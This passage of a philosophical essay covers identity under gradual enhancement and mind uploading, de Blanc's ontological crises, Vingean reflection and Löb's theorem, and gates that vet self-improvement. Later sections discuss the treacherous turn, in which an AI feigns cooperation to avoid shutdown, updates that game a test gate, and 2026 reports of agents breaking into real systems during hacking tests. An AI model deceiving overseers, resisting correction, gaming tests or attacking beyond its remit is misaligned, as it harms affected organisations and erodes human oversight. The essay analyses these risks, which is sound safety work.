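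Small steps give Ines chances to stop. She could measure each procedure's effect against her values at 35 instead of last year's, much as Brennan measures each enhancement against a person's starting point. She would stop after the sixth procedure, because the seventh would take her below half. But by then she is 41 and may no longer care about the old standard. She could ask the clinic in advance to refuse her the seventh, as a smoker might ask a friend to hide the cigarettes. But smokers often agree later that the friend was right, while Ines at 41 may think her less intelligent younger self is holding her back. Danaher doubts that any one stage of a life should have authority over another. If he is right, neither the younger nor the older Ines can simply overrule the other.

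Gradual change helps more with the metaphysical question of whether Ines survives. If a person survives whenever each stage is closely connected to the next, Ines survives all twenty procedures, because neighbouring stages share 90 per cent of her concerns and presumably most of her memories. The same change in one operation might leave too little connection for her to survive. So small steps may ensure that the woman of 55 is Ines without giving the Ines of 35 a reason to want to become her.

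### Merging with a machine

Even this advantage depends on which theory of personal identity is true. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a clinic in 2045 that gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to remote computers over five years. They ask whether the customer would survive. Knowingly giving up a property she can't exist without would amount to suicide, even if the resulting mind were far more intelligent.

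On a psychological theory of identity, she might survive if her memories and personality carried over. But if a person is essentially her living brain, too little of it will eventually remain for her to survive, and spreading the replacement over five years only delays her death. If she is a soul, her survival depends on whether the soul stays with the altered brain. Some philosophers deny that there is a self. On their view, there is nobody to survive, though she might still want to add a more intelligent being to the world.

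Susan Schneider also criticises the idea, popular among supporters of merging, that a person is a pattern of information that could run on any suitable machine. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she uses the example of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan he is dismayed to find himself still in his old body, while the android believes that it is Jake. They have the same pattern but are two different individuals, so the right pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. Schneider considers adding the condition that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. That would make the original the real Jake, but also mean that nobody could survive by uploading.

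Asking the customer afterwards wouldn't settle whether she had survived, because the resulting being would remember her life and probably say it was her either way. Schneider thinks researchers might find out whether chips can support consciousness by replacing a small part of a patient's brain and asking what had changed, but she can't see how they could test theories of identity similarly. Turner and Schneider therefore advise people to add devices that work alongside healthy brain tissue rather than replace it. They also want clinics to tell customers about the philosophical dispute, as doctors tell patients about medical risks. Their advice about devices is sensible for someone whose main aim is to survive, but it doesn't settle Agar's evaluative question, since a device that leaves every neuron in place could still change what its user cares about.

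Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that many supporters of merging rely on two incompatible views of personal identity. They want to be the ones who survive, which makes sense if being the same person is a deep fact with a yes-or-no answer. But they believe they would survive merging because they take identity to consist only of certain kinds of continuity, which come in degrees.

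Weir's example is an operation that replaces half of someone's brain with silicon. On the second view, once people know how much of her memory and character has survived, there may be no further fact about whether she herself has survived. They can only decide how much continuity to require, as historians might decide whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, Weir argues that nothing so arbitrary could deserve the enormous importance people attach to their own survival.

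Other philosophers dispute that last step. Even Parfit allowed that people could reasonably place some value on the continuities themselves, such as someone in the future remembering their experiences and carrying out their plans. Ines could then ask how much of what she loved at 35 the woman of 55 would keep, instead of whether that woman would really be her.

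## An AI system that outgrows its own picture of the world

Ines could at least name what she cared about at 35 and look for it again at 55. After an AI system improves, its goal might concern things that its new picture of the world doesn't contain. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world.

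De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep part of a space at a certain temperature. Its goal depends on the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The agent now predicts events better but cannot tell which ones to aim for.

### From two rooms to five

A hypothetical robot models a building as two rooms, a dark one to the west and a bright one to the east. Its programmers gave the east room a value of 10 and the west room a value of 0. The robot then learns that the building has five rooms in a row. Rooms 1 and 2 are dark, rooms 4 and 5 are bright, and a faulty lamp lights room 3 half the time. None of the five rooms has a value yet.

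De Blanc's method searches for the best translation between the two models. It matches each new room with a weighted mix of old rooms, and each old room with a weighted mix of new ones. It then tests how well one model's translated predictions match the other's. For example, the new model predicts that going west from room 4 leads to room 3. Room 4 translates into the old east room, and in the old model going west from there leads to the west room. The penalty for this prediction is zero if the west room always translates back into room 3, and log₂ 4, or 2 bits, if it does so only one time in four.

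The method adds up these penalties for every room and action, in both directions, along with similar penalties for predictions about what the robot will see. It then searches for the translation with the smallest total. In this building, the best translation that treats east and west alike gives each new room the average of the old values, weighted by the matched proportions.

| New room | Light | Matching old room | Value |
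|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dark | West | 0 |
| 2 | Dark | West | 0 |
| 3 | Bright half the time | Half west, half east | 5 |
| 4 | Bright | East | 10 |
| 5 | Bright | East | 10 |

De Blanc tested the method on an agent whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's original model of the corridor had four places, but it then discovered that there were five. His program matched each end of the old model almost perfectly with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third places. The agent's goal was therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

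This was an easy case because the agent could see when it was at an end. Even so, the program found several solutions from random starting points, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs.

### Where the translation is arbitrary

In the building, the programmers may have wanted the robot near the east entrance, which is in room 5. The old model couldn't distinguish room 5 from room 4, so the translation gives both rooms the same value.

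The value of room 3 is harder to defend. A robot in room 3 knows exactly where it is, but the method gives the room only half the value because it matches the old east room imperfectly. The robot would therefore leave room 3 for a gamble worth 6, with a 60 per cent chance of room 5 and a 40 per cent chance of room 1. If the lamp worked more often, room 3 would resemble the old east room more closely and its value would rise, even if the programmers had never cared about light.

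The method also gives errors in predicting what the robot sees the same weight as errors in predicting where it goes, though other weights would be just as reasonable. De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc, applies only to certain kinds of model and takes too much computing for large ones. I think the deeper difficulty is that two models can predict the same events without containing any information about why someone wanted one of those events to happen.

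Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal by what its sensors receive, such as a reward signal, because the sensors stay the same when its model of the world changes. But de Blanc wants agents to change the world, and an agent that values only a signal may try to manipulate the signal instead.

People's values survive many discoveries about what the world is made of. Someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still puts plates on it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, suggests that this is because people's values concern tables and chairs, not atoms. It leaves open what happens when a discovery changes the level that people's values concern. For example, a missionary who wants to save souls and comes to believe that there are none can't solve the problem by looking at a more detailed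 model.

In *Will Superintelligences Experience Philosophical Distress?*, Messerly (2015) worries that a superintelligence might be distressed to learn that it lives in a simulation or that happiness isn't worth pursuing. An ontological crisis doesn't require distress, because the robot needs a value for room 3 whether or not it can be upset.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

An agent that improves itself also has to decide whether to trust the result. *New report* (2015) summarises a paper on this by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the summary. They argue that an agent must reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, which they call Vingean reflection, because an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart.

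People do this routinely, as when a driver plans a route to a new city without planning each step. *Vingean reflection*, an online article on the idea, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them and had good reason to believe it would try to win.

The chess example is unusually simple because winning means the same thing however well a program plays. *Embedded Agency* compares the harder case to helping a toddler, whose wishes may rest on ideas about the world that the helper can see make no sense. A successor with a better model of the world might find the same is true of the goals of the agent that built it.

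The standard theory of rational choice doesn't help much here, because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs and would therefore already know its successor's choices. So researchers have studied agents that rely on formal proofs.

Suppose the first agent will switch on a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It can't list these actions, but it can build a successor that takes an action only after proving it safe. The first agent then needs just one general principle, that whatever the successor proves is true. If both agents use the same axioms, the first must also accept that whatever it proves is true.

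Löb's theorem makes that impossible for any consistent system of ordinary logic that can reason about its own proofs. Let S be any statement, such as "this plan is safe", and suppose the system accepts that if S is provable, then S is true. Logicians can construct a sentence P that means "if P is provable, then S is true". The argument then takes four steps.

1. Suppose P is provable. The system can then prove what P says, and can also prove that P is provable. Together these give a proof of S.
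2. The system accepts that S is true if it is provable, so S is true.
3. The system has now shown that if P is provable, S is true. But that is what P says, so it has proved P.
4. Since P is provable, S is true.

These steps work whether or not the plan is safe. An agent that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove any plan safe, which would make its proofs worthless. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way once they allow self-referring sentences, and proposes two that avoid the problem.

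An agent can often prove that axioms weaker than its own are sound, so it could build a successor that uses them. But if every agent in a chain did this, each could prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions by other researchers in which each agent in an endless series justifies activating the next, and none falls below a set strength.

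The opposite mistake is to trust a successor without reason. An agent that has to press a button once, on any day, can leave it for tomorrow because it trusts its future self to make sure the job gets done. Its future self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. *Embedded Agency* calls this the procrastination paradox, and says that the solutions so far avoid both problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that look for a good enough result rather than the best one.

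Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real systems would rely entirely on proofs. A system could assign a statement a degree of confidence before proving it. One way to do this is logical induction, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares to pricing statements like stocks while a slower process proves more of them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that reasoning with probabilities only partly avoids the limits set by Löb's theorem, but that these limits do not make self-improvement impossible. People also rely on their future reasoning without proof that it will be sound, as a surgeon does when she schedules an operation.

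### Testing each improvement

Developers usually rely on tests rather than proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a "gate", a program that examines each proposed update to an agent and always either accepts or rejects it. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

The proof uses an update designed to defeat the gate. Suppose the present agent scores 0. The updated agent runs the gate on itself, then scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate either accepts an update that brings no improvement or rejects one that does. Making the gate's decisions partly random doesn't help, even if the gate only has to be right two times out of three on every update.

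This is a worst case, since few real updates contain a copy of the gate. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics behind it is old. The theorem shows only that no gate can be perfectly safe and also accept every improvement. A gate that rejects everything is still perfectly safe. But a system that learns what a gate tends to accept could produce an update like theirs without anyone intending it.

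If the gate considers a limited number of proposals and runs each for a limited time, it can reliably find one that raises the score within that time. But that update may harm the agent's performance over a longer period. Suppose the test lasts an hour, and each update raises the test score by 2 points but lowers the agent's performance over a year by 1 point. After twenty updates, the test score is up by 40 and performance over a year is down by 20, even though the gate measured every test score correctly. Moser and colleagues prove that such a chain of updates is possible. As with Ines's procedures, each step is acceptable by the standard applied at the time.

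### The sordid stumble and the treacherous turn

Bostrom doubts that people who can't verify a more capable system in advance can count on seeing it go wrong in time to stop it. In what he calls a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is too strong to stop.

*Treacherous Turn*, an online summary of the debate, gives two reasons why a system might behave this way. A weak system may gain more by cooperating and trading than by using force, and it may want to appear friendly so that its operators don't shut it down or change its goals. Both reasons disappear once the system is strong enough. The first doesn't require deception, because cooperation really is the system's best choice while it is weak.

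The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagreed in 2016, arguing that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, since "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". On this view, a system with bad values would reveal them while it was still bad at lying. Others have called this kind of early exposure a "sordid stumble".

The chance of catching a system that lies depends heavily on how long it lies clumsily. If people catch each bad lie 30 per cent of the time, to use an invented figure, and each catch is independent of the others, a system that tells ten bad lies has about a 3 per cent chance of escaping notice. A system that tells only two before it becomes skilful has a 49 per cent chance. Nobody knows the real figures. A system might also foresee that it would be caught and avoid lying while it is still clumsy.

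Goertzel's comparison between having values and faking them may also be too favourable to his argument. Many tasks reward a system for becoming more capable in general, but few reward it for having exactly the goals people have. Some systems might also mislead people from the start without ever telling a clumsy first lie. For example, a program that selects news stories and learns from readers' ratings of how biased the stories are may learn to show stories that match its readers' prejudices.

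Visible misbehaviour is also not enough by itself to solve the problem. If developers adjust the system until the bad behaviour stops appearing, they may hide a bad goal without removing it. Goertzel's argument is therefore strongest when the system is slow to become a good liar and its developers treat early misbehaviour as a reason to find the cause.

### Whether a superintelligence would still make mistakes

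The treacherous turn scenario assumes that the system is very good at judging what it can do. The online essay *superintelligent ai will make mistakes* questions this for anything radically new. It argues that people learn how to do things mostly by trying and failing, and that theoretical knowledge comes largely from writing down the results. A superintelligence attempting something that nobody has ever done has no such results to read, so it will fail at first like anyone else.

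This would not make it safe. The author expects that people would not be able to recognise its errors and thinks it could kill them by accident, for example through a mishap in advanced physics. It might also become reluctant to do what people asked, knowing that it was likely to fail.

Readers agreed that mistakes were possible but doubted that they would matter much. One pointed out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, and that errors like this hardly affect people's superiority over chimpanzees. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that even a moderately superhuman system could defeat humanity because of human incompetence. A system that makes mistakes can still be dangerous if it is better than the people trying to stop it.

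The more direct reply is that a superintelligence could learn from other people's failures. Students already avoid most of their predecessors' mistakes by learning from books and schools. The same reader suspected that existing records contain far more practical knowledge than anyone has extracted, perhaps enough to do many new things without further experiments.

Another reader thought mistakes would almost disappear because a superintelligence could practise in simulations. A simulation can need little data when the world consists of many identical parts. Modelling a million molecules separately, with five numbers for each, would require estimating five million numbers, but only five if all the molecules follow the same rules. The system could then build simulations of cells from simulations of molecules, and so on up to whole societies.

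That reader acknowledged that this works only if the real world has the same structure as the simulation. The robot with the two-room model could practise in simulation for a thousand years and become very skilful within its model without discovering the other three rooms. The reader also accepted that a system can't simulate a mind smarter than itself without in effect building one, which is the problem of Vingean reflection again.

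Simulation and records probably remove most errors in familiar areas such as chess or well-understood chemistry. They help least where the system's model leaves something out, and the system may not know where that is. It would then need feedback from the real world, which can be slow however fast the system thinks.

### How today's systems differ

Much of this literature is about a hypothetical single AI that enlarges itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much further improvement each improvement would produce, and illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor. Each fission led to 1.0006 more on average, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. Without that delay, the same average would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to intervene.

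Most of today's language models don't grow in this way. They have all their parameters from the start of training, which can take weeks or months. This gives developers time to test them, somewhat as the late neutrons gave the physicists time. Developers also don't normally write down a value for each state of the world. A model learns its picture of the world and how to behave at the same time, so de Blanc's crisis rarely arises in its exact form.

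Sudden increases in capacity still happen, mainly after training. A developer can lengthen a model's context window, give it new tools or let it compute for longer before it answers. Tools are a little like the robotic thumb, since they increase what the model can do more than how much information it can process. But they also change the consequences of its actions. A command that once appeared only in an exercise may now delete a real file. The model has to detect the difference, and its training may have given it little practice at that.

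### The incident reports of 2026

Reports from the summer of 2026 give some evidence of agents going wrong in such situations. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability.

Anthropic's incidents happened in misconfigured tests. An agent in such a test could easily mistake a real company for part of the exercise, which would be a serious misjudgment of its situation. But the people who set up the test would have made the first mistake, and an agent can't be expected to know everything they got wrong.

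The OpenAI case looks less like a misunderstanding. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning and reported in August 2026 that they seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. An agent could do that with an accurate picture of where it was and what it was attacking.

These incidents give Goertzel some support, because capable agents misbehaved in ways that people noticed, though not always quickly. About a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Reports like these also omit anything that nobody detected, so we can learn little from them about how often a system misbehaves without being caught.

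Developers could test whether an agent attacked because it misjudged its situation by repeating the test in a sealed copy of the network and changing only what they tell the agent. In some runs they would say that the targets were part of the exercise, and in others that they were real and off limits. If the agent attacked only when told that the targets were part of the exercise, it had probably misjudged its situation in the original incident. If it attacked in both cases, a more accurate picture of the world would not have been enough to stop it, unless it had guessed that the warning was part of the test.
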